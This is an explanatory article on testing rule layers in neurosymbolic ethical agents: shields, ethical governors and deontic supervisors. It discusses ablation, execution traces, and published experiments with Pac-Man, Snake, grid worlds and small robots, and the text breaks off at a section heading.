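# Rule-layer ablation and execution traces in neurosymbolic ethical agents

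## How rule layers work and what it means for a rule to be used

A neurosymbolic ethical agent is a robot or computer program that pairs a learned decision-maker, usually a neural network, with explicit rules about what it may and may not do. The rules, which form the "symbolic" half, are logical statements that a person can read and edit. Such agents belong to machine ethics, the branch of AI ethics concerned with how machines can behave ethically, rather than how their builders should. *Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field by Winfield, Michael and colleagues, found only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all with very limited ethics in constrained laboratory settings. Much of the remaining work uses games and simulators.

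Some designers keep the rules in a separate component, the rule layer, which allows two kinds of test. In ablation, a tester disables the layer and compares the agent's behaviour with and without it. A tester can also read the execution trace, a step-by-step record of a run that includes the facts that went into the layer, the rules that applied and the action that came out. Interpreting either test requires some knowledge of the parts on both sides of the layer.

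### From sensors to action

A care robot in a nursing home might have a single rule that it must not enter an occupied bathroom. Its camera and microphone supply only pixels and sound, so a fact extractor turns this input into statements the rule can use, such as "bathroom 2 is occupied". Meanwhile the base policy, the decision-maker that would act alone if there were no rules, proposes entering bathroom 2 to deliver towels. The rule layer applies its norm base (the rules, definitions and priorities) to the extracted facts and finds that entry is forbidden. An enforcement step combines this verdict with the proposal, and the robot waits in the corridor.

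In symbols, let *s* be the situation, *L(s)* the facts extracted from it, *π(s)* the base policy's proposal and *E* the rule layer together with its enforcement step. The action taken is

a = E(L(s), π(s)).

The rule layer receives only *L(s)*, whereas the base policy works from *s*, or at least from the full sensor reading. If the fact extractor mistakes a dressing gown on a hook for a person, the rule layer will apply its rules correctly, but as if a person were there.

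In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) call the fact extractor an observer function, which attaches a label to each state. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) have the user write it as a short Python function that converts each observation into values for the variables of a safety model. In a grid game this can be as simple as copying two coordinates, but extracting facts about a real building is harder. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), whose agent plays Pac-Man, warn in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* that in more complex applications their rule layer can only reason as accurately as the agent can approximate the relevant features of its surroundings.

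### Reinforcement learning in brief

In most of this literature, the base policy comes from reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the current *state* of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical *reward*. A *policy* maps states to actions, and training adjusts it to raise the total reward the agent can expect, usually with later rewards counting for less. An *episode* is one complete run, such as a game or a delivery round. Many algorithms estimate a value *Q(s, a)*, the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and then choose the action with the highest value. Because these estimates rank the actions, the agent can fall back on its second choice if a rule layer blocks its first. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that penalizing bad actions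 during training does not guarantee that the trained agent will never choose one.

### Governors, shields and deontic reasoners

Winfield and colleagues trace the earliest practical proposal for an ethical governor to the roboticist Ronald Arkin. Arkin's 2009 prototype restricted the weapons of a simulated military drone. It turned perception into assertions such as "target is near a cultural landmark", checked them against stored prohibitions and obligations, and allowed an attack only if no prohibition applied and at least one obligation did. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor suppressed the strike. The drone's underlying controller proposed attacking every enemy target it identified, so that the governor would have something to suppress. How often a rule layer intervenes in a demonstration therefore depends on the base policy as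 much as on the rules.

Later governors simulate consequences. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, put an "Ethical Layer" on a small humanoid robot, with a second robot standing in for a human. About once a second the layer generated alternative destinations, predicted where both robots would end up, and scored each outcome by the final distance *d*, in metres, from a spot marked as dangerous:

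q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))).

A robot that ends on the dangerous spot scores about 0.08, and one that ends a metre away scores more than 0.99. The layer combined the two robots' scores in a way that put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety last. It overrode the current goal only if the best and worst alternatives differed by more than 0.2. In the first experiment, the robot started towards the dangerous spot and the layer redirected it. The second experiment added a human order to go there. This dropped the robot's own score from the sum and made all the alternatives equal, so the layer let the robot follow the order.

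A shield is a rule layer that software computes in advance from a formal safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate it with a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Once the inflow valve opens, it has to stay open for at least three seconds, and up to two litres a second may flow in. The shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because up to six more litres could flow in before the valve can close. The 93-litre limit isn't written in the specification; the software derives it by planning ahead.

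Shields come in two forms. A *pre-shield* acts before the choice and hands the base policy a list of permitted actions. A *post-shield* acts after the choice, passing a safe proposal through and replacing an unsafe one. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, describes the first as a mask over the actions and the second as an overwrite. In the version that Pranger and Könighofer built, each action has a *risk*, the probability of ending in an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. With a threshold *δ*, the two forms are

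pre-shield(s) = all actions a with risk(s, a) ≤ δ

post-shield(s, a) = a if risk(s, a) ≤ δ, and otherwise a fallback f(s, a).

Their sample code looks 15 steps ahead and sets *δ* at 0.05. If no action meets the threshold, the pre-shield falls back on the least risky actions. Both forms can come from the same computation. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) formally derives each from the "maximally permissive" strategy, which lists for every situation all the actions that still leave a way to stay safe.

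Alshiekh and colleagues also require *minimal interference*, meaning that the shield blocks an action only when it must. They prove that their shield meets this requirement, in the sense that whenever it blocks an action, there is an environment consistent with the simplified model and everything observed so far in which taking that action leaves some chance of a violation, whatever the agent does next. This guarantee is relative to the model. A crude model allows many environments, so the shield may block actions that are harmless in the real one. Minimal interference also doesn't determine what replaces a blocked action, so two post-shields that block the same proposals can still produce different behaviour. In the 2017 construction, the replacement is an arbitrary safe action, fixed in advance. Pranger and Könighofer leave the choice to the user, who might choose braking, the least risky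 action, or the safe action with the highest *Q* value.

The third family, deontic reasoners, uses the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Neufeld and colleagues built a "normative supervisor" for a Pac-Man agent under a rule against eating ghosts. On each move, the supervisor translates the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into facts. Definitions then connect the rule to specific moves. For example, if a ghost is vulnerable and within reach to the north, moving north counts as eating it. A theorem prover derives that moving north is forbidden, the supervisor removes that move from the options, and the base policy picks the best of the rest. The supervisor uses the same filter for obligations. Since the agent can take only one action at a time, *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) adds constraints under which an obligation to take one action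 rules out all the others. If no action complies, the supervisor offers the least bad one.

Deontic reasoners handle exceptions better than a flat list of bans because their rules can be *defeasible*, meaning that a conclusion stands unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats it. For example, "do not enter an occupied bathroom" might give way to "enter if the person inside calls for help". In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), arguments from several stakeholders determine whether a norm applies in a given context. Deontic reasoning can also be easier to update than a shield, which designers compute before the agent starts. The Pac-Man supervisor reasons afresh at each move, so its norm base can change while the agent is running.

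### Four things "the agent used the rule" can mean

When people say that an agent used its rule, they may mean any of four things, and they often present evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the agent *consulted* the rule, meaning that the layer ran before the robot moved and the rule was in the norm base at the time. The care robot consults the rule even in a corridor with no bathroom in sight. An execution trace shows whether the agent consulted the rule, provided the trace has an entry for every decision and identifies the version of the norm base in force.

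A stronger claim is that the rule *fired*, meaning that its conditions held and the reasoner drew its conclusion. For example, if the robot passes bathroom 2 on its way to the kitchen while somebody is in the shower, the rule fires and forbids entry, even though the robot was never going in. The reasoner's log shows whether the rule fired and, in a deontic system, whether an exception defeated it. A shield may have no such log, because computing the shield reduces the specification to a table of states and permitted actions. The nearest equivalent is a record of which actions the shield blocked.

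Most people care about whether the rule *altered the decision*, meaning that the robot did something other than what its base policy would have done in the same state without the layer. A list of fired rules cannot establish this, because the base policy's alternative action never happened. With a post-shield, the evidence is easy to get because the proposed action reaches the shield, and the tester only has to save it next to the final action. With a pre-shield or a deontic filter, the base policy may never produce its unrestricted choice, so the tester has to obtain it separately. One way is log-only mode, in which the layer records its verdicts without enforcing them. Ablation shows more broadly how whole runs differ.

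The last claim is that the rule changed the decision and the facts it relied on were true. In the robot's case, this means it stopped at the door because it detected a person, and a person was there. Neither ablation nor the trace can show that the person was there. The trace contains only what the fact extractor reported, and removing the layer changes the robot's behaviour just as much if the "person" was a dressing gown as if it was a resident. The tester needs a separate source of evidence, such as a door sensor or a nurse who reviews the footage.

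In an invented example, the robot makes 1,000 decisions in a week and the layer runs on every one. In 120 of them, the fact extractor reports an occupied bathroom within reach and the rule fires. In 90 of those, the base policy was headed elsewhere. In the other 30, it proposed to enter and the layer stopped it, which gives an alteration rate (altered decisions divided by all decisions) of 3%. The nurse's review finds a person in the bathroom in 24 of the 30. Depending on what counts as use, the robot used the rule 1,000, 120, 30 or 24 times.

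The review also found five decisions in which the fact extractor reported an occupied room as empty and the robot went in. The rule did not fire, so the firing log does not reveal these errors. An ablation would not reveal them either, because the robot enters with or without the layer. Only the review shows that the rule prevented 24 of the 29 entries (83%) that the base policy proposed while someone was inside.

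A working layer can have a low alteration rate. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that an agent that never attempts an unsafe action acts as it would without a shield. Neufeld and colleagues had such a policy in Pac-Man, which avoided ghosts anyway. A single rule can also change a decision even when the layer as a whole does not. In Vanderelst and Winfield's second experiment, the robot went where it was already going, so removing the whole layer would have made no difference. But the obedience rule had cancelled the redirection seen in the first experiment, and removing that rule alone would have sent the robot somewhere else. A report that a rule altered a decision should therefore state whether it compares the agent with one that has no layer or with one that lacks only that rule.

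### Why a separate component is easier to test

Researchers who apply reinforcement learning to machine ethics mostly train the principle into the policy. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) list 22 works that modify the reward function to get ethical behaviour and eight that modify the policy, with some overlap. The principle has no separate location in such an agent. A disposition to avoid occupied bathrooms may exist somewhere in the weights, but it shares them with everything else the network has learnt, and nobody knows in advance which weights to remove. Alcaraz observes that such methods do not guarantee what exactly the system learns.

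A tester could train a second network without the ethical penalty and compare the two, but the comparison would be imprecise. The second network will have explored different states and may differ in route planning, speed and other respects, any of which could explain why it enters more or fewer bathrooms. With a separate rule layer, the tester can freeze the base policy, run it on the same state with and without the layer, and attribute any difference to the layer. If the policy involves chance, both runs need the same random numbers.

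A separate rule layer also makes rules easier to edit. Neufeld and colleagues object that when principles are embedded in learning, designers must retrain the policy from scratch each time they change a norm. An article on AIhub reports the same drawback in normative restraining bolts, a method that enforces norms through penalties during training. To find out what each rule contributes, a tester would need a training run per rule. With a separate layer, the tester can just delete the rule's line. The reasoner can be replaced too. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilt the Pac-Man supervisor around a different logic engine and ran it on the same game.

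Vanderelst and Winfield concede that a designer could spread the ethical functions across the whole controller, and they think biological brains probably work that way. They argue for a separate layer on engineering grounds. People can scrutinise it independently of the controller, and it can produce a report after a failure because it has access to all the data it uses to permit or prohibit an action.

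This argument is persuasive for a base policy that learnt its task without the rule layer. It is weaker when the policy learnt with the layer in place, because the two may have adapted to each other. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that a policy trained behind a post-shield may still contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. Switching it off then shows how dependent the policy has become on the shield, not how the robot would have behaved if it had never had one.

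The separation also ends at the fact extractor. In a robot with a camera, this component is likely to be a neural network, and its training determines what counts as "occupied". Winfield and colleagues call the accurate perception of risk and context non-trivial even in controlled environments. For a care robot, they add, the risk changes with the person's frailty and with whether a nurse is in the room. An update to the vision model can change when the robot enters bathrooms even if the rules stay the same, so a test record needs to include the versions of both the fact extractor and the norm base.

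## Switching the rule layer off in a finished agent

Ablation is simplest when the base policy learnt its task before the rule layer was attached, because the policy cannot have come to depend on the layer. Most of the work is making sure that the runs with and without the layer differ in nothing else.

### The procedure

The tester first freezes the policy by stopping both learning and exploration (the random actions that many agents try during training in case they turn out well). If learning continues during the test, the policies of the two versions diverge, because the one without the layer earns rewards for acts that the layer would have blocked. Comparing the policy's stored weights before and after the test shows whether it changed.

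Next, the tester decides what "off" means. The tester can remove the layer, leave it running but let every action through, or use log-only mode. These settings can produce different results.

Both versions then need the same starting states and the same random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's sequence of random choices. Each source of chance also needs its own seed. Suppose the care robot and the simulator share one sequence, which the robot uses to choose between tied routes and the simulator uses to decide when residents leave their rooms. After the layer's first veto, one version may face an extra tie and use an extra number, and from then on the residents behave differently in the two runs. Physical robots never start twice in exactly the same way, so with them the tester can only alternate the two versions and do more runs.

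Finally, the tester runs both versions and records violations, task success and reward. The tester should count violations outside the rule layer, for instance in the simulator, because the layer's own log misses violations caused by the fact extractor's mistakes. Task success and reward should be recorded separately because the reward function may give points for the forbidden act, in which case an agent that follows the rules gets less reward even if it does the task just as well.

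Suppose the care robot makes the same 200 simulated delivery rounds with and without the rule layer. It enters an occupied bathroom in 18 rounds without the layer and in three with it. Because the rounds match, the tester can also compare them pair by pair. In 16 pairs the robot enters only without the layer, in two it enters both times, and in one it enters only with the layer. If the layer made no difference, a split at least as lopsided as 16 to 1 would occur about once in 3,600 such tests.

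In the odd pair, the layer may have stopped the robot at one door, and the delay may have meant that it reached a second bathroom just after someone the camera missed had gone in. The layer would then have caused a violation, which the totals of 18 and three do not show.

### What "off" can mean

Removing the layer connects the base policy directly to the robot's motors. This comes closest to showing what most people want to know, which is what the agent would do if nobody had built the layer. But it also removes everything else the layer did. Many post-shields have a default action, such as braking, that may also take over when the policy crashes or returns a command the robot cannot carry out. Without the layer, the robot might continue with its last command instead. Collisions would then rise, and the tester would credit the rules with preventing accidents that the default action had prevented.

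Switching off the rule layer also removes the delay it adds. In the Pac-Man tests, Neufeld and colleagues found that the theorem prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average to reach its conclusions, and 97 at most. When no move complied with the rules, working out the least bad one took 45.6 milliseconds on average. Pac-Man can wait for an answer because the game advances one move at a time, but a robot that is already moving can't, so removing the layer may change how soon it reacts.

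The effect of removing the layer also depends on where the designers drew its boundary. In the 2016 version of Vanderelst and Winfield's architecture, the module that generates alternative destinations is inside the Ethical Layer, so removing the layer would also remove those alternatives. The journal version, *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (2017), describes the same robots and experiments but has the robot's ordinary controller generate the alternatives, which it would still do without the layer.

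Some of these problems can be avoided by keeping the layer running, with its delay and its default action, but having it approve every proposal. The tester should override the verdict at the last step and leave the rules in place, because an empty norm base does not always permit everything. Deleting all the rules of Arkin's military governor, for instance, would have blocked every attack, since none could go ahead without an obligation. Approving every proposal has the opposite bias to removing the layer, and makes the layer look less useful than it is if the default action is part of the protection. For example, a robot that stops whenever the camera feed drops out would still protect people in the "off" condition.

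Log-only mode is the most informative setting, but its numbers are the easiest to misread. Once the robot ignores a veto, it is in a situation the layer would have kept it out of. Suppose it enters an occupied bathroom and stays for 20 decisions, each of which the layer marks as forbidden. The log then holds at least 20 vetoes, whereas an enforcing layer might have issued only one. If the layer has a memory, its later verdicts may also depend on violations that enforcement would have prevented.

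When resources allow, it is worth testing the agent both with the layer removed and with the layer set to let everything through. Suppose the care robot enters occupied bathrooms in 18 rounds with the layer removed, in 12 with everything let through, and in three with the layer enforcing its rules. The layer as a whole then prevents violations in 15 rounds, and the rules account for nine of those. The other six are due to the default action, the delay or some other part of the layer.

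### Pac-Man with and without the supervisor

The fullest published example of this kind of test is the Pac-Man study by Neufeld and colleagues. Pac-Man moves through a maze of 20 by 11 cells with 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange. He earns ten points per pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses a point with every move. The game ends if a ghost catches him, but eating a power pellet makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, and he can then eat them for 200 points each. The highest possible score is about 2,170, or 1,370 without eating ghosts. The researchers call the rule against eating ghosts "vegan".

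Two base policies were each trained on 250 games with no ethical rule. Neufeld (2023) explains how they differ in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Both estimate the value of a move as a weighted sum of a few features, such as the distance to the nearest pellet. The "safe" policy has one feature for the number of ghosts a step away, scared or not, so it learns to avoid all ghosts. The "hungry" policy has separate features for scared and ordinary ghosts, and it learns to eat the scared ones and avoid the ordinary ones. A third agent moves at random. Each agent played 1,000 games without the supervisor and 1,000 with it.

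| Base policy | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Off | 90.9% | 1607.6 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Hungry | On | 90.7% | 1209.86 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| Safe | Off | 90.5% | 1208.11 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| Safe | On | 91.4% | 1216.67 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Random | Off | 0% | −445.44 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Random | On | 0% | −449.13 | 0 | 0.003 |

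"Off" here means the supervisor is absent. This is reasonable for this game, since the policy can always supply a legal move by itself and the ghosts wait for its move.

With the hungry policy, the number of ghosts eaten falls from about 1,740 per thousand games to 43, and the average score drops by 398 points. Lost bonuses from eating 1.7 fewer ghosts per game, as the rule demands, account for 339 of those points. The tiny change in wins explains only about two of the remaining 59. The rest may come from detours, or from lost games that ended with more food still on the board. Neufeld and colleagues note in a related test that the policy has no information about which moves the supervisor will block, so its second choice may be a poor one.

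The win rate hardly changes. With 1,000 games in each condition, the difference between two win rates near 91% is uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points either way, so the data rule out a loss of more than about three points but not a smaller one. The safe policy's apparent improvement from 90.5% to 91.4% is within that margin, so there is no reason to think that the supervisor made that agent better at the game.

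With the safe policy, the supervisor reduces the number of ghosts eaten per thousand games from 67 to 20. The same supervisor, with the same rule and maze, therefore prevents about 47 violations, compared with nearly 1,700 under the hungry policy. The percentage reductions are closer (70% and 98%), which is a good reason to report the raw counts as well. With random play, the number of ghosts eaten falls from 14 to 3. The random agent rarely breaks the rule even without a supervisor, presumably because it seldom survives long enough to find a power pellet.

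So an ablation measures the rule layer and the policy together, not the layer alone. With the supervisor on, the hungry and safe agents perform similarly, scoring 1,210 and 1,217 points and winning about equally often. Their ablation results differ so much because the policies behave differently with the supervisor off. A developer could make almost any rule layer look impressive by pairing it with a reckless policy, or redundant by pairing it with a cautious one. The layer-off row shows how the policy behaves on its own, so it is the first thing to check in a report of this kind.

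The remaining violations also depend on the policy. Neufeld found from the supervisor's violation reports that Pac-Man had no compliant move in any of these cases. He was nearly always in a corridor or corner with a scared ghost on either side. The supervisor checks only the next move, so it can't steer him away from such a trap. The hungry agent still ate 43 ghosts and the safe agent 20, which fits the idea that an agent that moves towards ghosts gets trapped between them more often.

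Without the supervisor, the safe policy ate almost nine times as many orange ghosts as blue ones (60 against seven), although its features don't distinguish between the colours. The paper doesn't explain this difference, and nearly all of the supervisor's measured effect on the safe policy comes from the orange ghosts. The change for blue ghosts, from seven to five, could easily be due to chance. I would be inclined to rerun the safe policy before relying on these results.

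The policy may also have kept learning during the test games. In a later experiment with a changed rule, violations rose unexpectedly, and Neufeld and colleagues attributed this to the learner's response to the rewards it received for eating ghosts. That explanation requires a policy that was still learning. They add that such rewards had little influence in the vegan tests because violations were so rare, but this applies only to the runs with the supervisor on. In the runs without it, the hungry agent collected about 350 points a game from ghosts. It had already learnt to eat them, so further learning may have changed little, but freezing the policy would have ruled out any effect.

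A test with too few games can also miss violations. In an earlier version of the study, *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues ran 100 games per condition. The hungry agent ate 0.89 blue and 0.81 orange ghosts per game without the supervisor and none with it, which they reported as full compliance. When a test finds no violations in *n* games, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 3/*n*, so 100 clean games still allow about three violating games in every hundred. The larger study then found 43 ghosts eaten in 1,000 games. Chance probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because an agent with that violation rate would get through 100 games cleanly less than 2% of the time. The researchers had also lengthened the training between the two studies, so they were testing a different policy.

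The effect of a rule can depend on the environment as much as on the policy. The vegan rule did not appear to reduce task success in the large maze, but Neufeld also tested it in a miniature maze of five by three cells with a single ghost. Without the supervisor, the agent won 68.5% of its games, scored 441.71 on average and ate 0.851 ghosts per game. With the supervisor, it ate none, but it won only 46.6% of its games and its average score fell to 25.22. The missing ghost bonuses account for about 170 of the 416 points lost. Most of the rest comes from games that turned from wins into losses, each of which lowers the score by about 1,000 points under the game's usual scoring. Neufeld suggests that a small maze has few safe places, so a blocked move is more likely to be fatal.

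### Robots with an ethical layer

Experiments on physical robots are slower, and the best documented ones leave out the run with the rule layer off. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) equipped a small wheeled robot, A, with a "consequence engine". Every half-second, the engine simulated about 30 possible moves up to ten seconds ahead and predicted what would happen to A and any other robot nearby. A second robot, H, stood in for a human and drove straight at a virtual hole, 60 centimetres square, that it could not sense. An overhead tracking system supplied the robots' positions, so the experiment did not test whether A could recognise danger with its own sensors.

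In the first trial, A drove to its goal alone and avoided the hole every time. In the second, H was heading for the hole, and A left its route to intercept it. H's own collision avoidance then made it swerve to safety, again in every run. The third trial added another stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole. Winfield's own account, *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), reports that A rescued one robot in 16 of the 33 runs, both in three and neither in 14. In the failures, A often started towards one robot, switched to the other and ran out of time.

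The first trial, which the researchers call a baseline, was not an ablation, because the consequence engine was running and only H was missing. Comparing the first two trials shows that A changes its route when H is in danger, but not what would have happened to H if A had lacked the ethical rule. It is reasonable to infer from H's design that it would have fallen into the hole, since it drove straight ahead and couldn't sense the hole, but nobody measured this.

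Disabling only the ethical part of the engine would be a better control than removing the whole engine, because the engine also kept A out of the hole. Without it, A's basic controller would have driven A straight in on the way to its goal. The ethical part consists of the rule that puts H's safety first and an extra pull towards robots in danger that speeds up A's reactions. With only that part disabled, A would drive past the hole as it did when alone, and the tester could count how often H happens to meet A and swerve away.

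In the dilemma trial, A rescued at least one robot in 19 of 33 runs (58%, with a margin of error from about 41% to 73%). If nearly every robot would have fallen in without help, this is strong evidence that the layer does something, but the size of its effect depends on how many would have fallen in. Winfield mentions multiple runs for the first two trials without giving a number, so a reader can't put a margin of error on their perfect scores.

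Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments, the first two of which tested self-preservation and obedience. In the third, a robot standing in for a human walked towards a dangerous spot. The ethical robot was heading elsewhere, but it turned to intercept the other robot and ended up nearer the danger than the robot it had stopped. The fourth experiment added an order to go to the other location, and the ethical robot intercepted the other robot before carrying out the order. In a version where the spot was safe, it followed the order without intercepting the other robot.

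These comparisons are well chosen, and they show that the robot's behaviour changes with orders and danger as the rules require. But they vary the situation and keep the layer on throughout. In the third and fourth experiments, both robots stop automatically if they come within half a metre of each other, so a layer-off run would have shown how often a robot without the layer blocks the other's path by accident.

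The paper plots five trials of each experiment. Five trials can establish that the mechanism works in a prepared situation, which is what a proof of concept needs, but not how reliable it is. A robot that succeeds only 55% of the time would still succeed in all five trials about one time in 20. The trials also can't establish whether the mechanism would work with a different controller.

### When switching the layer off changes nothing

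If an agent behaves the same with and without the rule layer, the rule may still have been active, because the policy and the rule may agree. In the 2016 version of the obedience experiment, the layer did not intervene. In the 2017 version, Vanderelst and Winfield add points for following an order and subtract them for disobeying it, so the layer selects the destination to which the robot is already walking. An ablation could not distinguish the two versions. To find out whether the rule can change the agent's behavior, the tester has to make the policy and the rule disagree, either by starting the agent in states where the policy is known to break the rule or by putting a less cautious policy under the layer, as was done with the hungry Pac-Man and the vegan rule.

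## Testing agents that were trained with the layer in place

The Pac-Man policies had learnt the game before anyone attached the supervisor, so removing it returned them to the conditions they had trained in. Many developers instead keep the rule layer on during training so that the agent does no damage while learning. Removing the layer from such an agent puts the policy in a situation it has never faced. If violations then rise, the policy may have been likely to break the rule however it was trained, or it may have failed to learn to avoid certain acts because the layer made them impossible.

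### What a policy learns behind a rule layer

Suppose the care robot trains in a simulator that deducts 100 points for entering an occupied bathroom, but a rule layer blocks every such entry. The robot therefore never receives the penalty. In the simplest algorithms, which keep a table of values, the value of entering an occupied bathroom never changes from its initial setting. A neural network estimates that value from similar experiences, and the most similar are visits to empty bathrooms, which have high values because they let the robot deliver towels. If the layer is then removed, this robot may enter occupied bathrooms more readily than one that trained without a layer and lost 100 points each time it entered one.

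With a post-shield, the designer must also decide what to record for training after a veto. Say the robot proposes to enter and the layer makes it wait. If the record pairs the proposal with the outcome of waiting, the robot learns that proposing to enter is harmless. If the record replaces the proposal with the action the robot took, the robot learns about waiting but nothing about entering. The designer can also record the proposal with a penalty, which comes closest to letting the robot experience the consequences of entering. Pranger and Könighofer warn that a post-shield's corrections can bias the learning signal.

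A layer can also help the policy learn. An agent that would otherwise crash within seconds may survive long enough to find the goal, and a policy that has learned the way to the goal may avoid crashing after the layer is removed. So the tester can't assume that training with the layer makes the effect of removing it look worse.

### The two-by-two design

To separate these effects, a tester has to run two sets of policies, one trained with the layer and one trained without it, each with the layer on and with it off. *Y(t, u)* is the average result, such as the share of successful rounds. The variable *t* is 1 if the layer was on in training and 0 if it was off, and *u* is 1 if the layer is on in the test run and 0 if it is off.

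| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | The layer's effect on a policy that never trained with it |
| Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) | The loss from removing the layer from a policy that trained with it |
| Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | What training with the layer did to the policy itself |
| Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | Whether training with the layer helps the policy work under it |

Learned dependence is the extra loss that removal causes in a policy that trained with the layer:

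D = [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)] − [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)].

If *D* is zero, removing the layer worsens both policies' results by the same amount, so the loss in performance is not evidence of an effect specific to training with the layer. If the result is a count of violations, where lower is better, the signs reverse.

Papers often compare only *Y(1,1)* with *Y(0,0)*, which changes both training and use. Pranger and Könighofer did this in two grid games, with five training runs per setting. Their unshielded agents kept falling into lava or getting caught throughout training, while the shielded ones rarely did. This is good evidence that a shield makes training safer. But they never tested the shielded agents without the shield, so the experiment doesn't show whether those agents had learnt to be careful.

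### All four combinations in a game of Snake

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues ran the complete design in a two-player version of the computer game Snake (*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). A snake wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off its opponent. At each crossing, a pre-shield looks about 15 steps ahead and blocks the corridors where the risk of a collision exceeds 1%.

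Könighofer and colleagues gave the agent 100 points for a win, 10 for an apple and −100 for a loss, which encouraged it to take risks to cut off the other snake. Some agents trained with an "informed" shield, which also deducted 100 points for every blocked action. One version of this shield kept the 1% risk limit during training, and another blocked only actions with a risk above 50%. After training, the researchers tested each policy in 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield.

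| Shield in training | Wins with shield off | Wins with shield on | Wins lost by removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| 1% limit, no penalties | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| 1% limit, penalties | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| 50% limit, penalties | 741 | 925 | 184 |

For the ordinary shield, *D* is 208 − 43, or 165 wins per thousand games, so about four fifths of the loss from removing the shield is due to how the policy trained. A tester with only the second row would credit the shield with 208 wins, nearly five times what it contributes to a policy that learnt without it. With the shield on, the two kinds of training give almost the same result (913 and 906, a gap that could easily be chance), so the weakness in the policy trained with the shield shows only when the shield is removed.

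The researchers paused training every 10,000 steps to play 1,000 games without the shield. In these games, the agents that had trained without it also collided less often than those that had trained with it, which matters because wins alone don't measure safety.

The penalties closed less than half of the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this is because the informed shield penalises a move that could lead to a crash later, while an unshielded agent also loses points for the move that immediately causes one. The link between the earlier move and the danger may be harder to learn. Penalties worked better for a more cautious agent that earned nothing for cutting off its opponent. With the strict 1% limit, they significantly reduced its collisions after the shield was removed.

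The study seems to have trained only one policy per row. A thousand games measure that policy's performance to within about three percentage points, but don't show how much a second training run would have differed. All three shielded policies did worse than the unshielded one, which makes a fluke less likely.

### When learning continues after removal

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) reports results that look much better for shielded training. The experiments used six grid worlds in which the agent has incomplete information. In one, a rover with noisy readings of its position and battery has to cross the grid without running out of energy. In another, an agent has to find its way out of a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started.

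| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

The paper's caption describes these figures as violations per episode, but also states that an episode can contain at most one. They must therefore be the number of episodes with a violation out of 5,000, averaged over the six worlds. On that reading, agents without a shield broke the safety rule in 63% of episodes during learning and 20% afterwards. The final rate was 10% when the shield was removed suddenly and 0.1% when it was removed gradually. The figures are for one learning algorithm, REINFORCE, but Carr and colleagues say their main observations generally hold for the others they tried.

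The sudden version removed the shield after 1,000 training episodes. All 1,867 violations occurred in the remaining 4,000 episodes, a rate of 47%, so these agents were far from safe when they lost the shield. But they kept learning, and could now experience the consequences of unsafe actions. The figure of 502 therefore measures the effect of a shielded start followed by thousands of ordinary training episodes, not the effect of removing the shield from a finished agent.

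In the gradual version, the shield acts with probability *p*, which falls from 1 to 0. During learning, the shield prevents most of the agent's mistakes but lets a few through. This partly explains the low violation count during learning, so the five violations afterwards are better evidence of what the agent learnt. Carr and colleagues' summary that agents remain safe after initial learning with a shield fits gradual removal, but a 10% violation rate after sudden removal is hard to call safe.

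Continued learning is probably the main reason the two studies seem to disagree, since Könighofer and colleagues tested their policies without further training. But the unshielded agents also differed. In Snake, the unshielded agent learnt the game well and won 87% of the time. In the grid worlds, rewards were so rare that unshielded agents often learnt little. An agent moving at random in the maze crashed after about 12 steps without the shield, but with it wandered for about 47 steps and reached the exit. Shielded agents therefore had far more successful episodes to learn from, and they were compared with a weak baseline.

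The dangers were different too. An agent that has learnt a good route through a maze of fixed traps can avoid them without having learnt that they are harmful. In Snake the danger moves, and the shielded agents had learnt to win by cutting off the opponent, which takes them close to a collision.

Neither study varied these factors separately. A tester can easily check the first factor by saving a copy of the policy when removing the shield. Running the copy without further learning shows the immediate effect of removal, and letting the original keep learning shows how quickly it recovers.

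### Dependence in 880 agents

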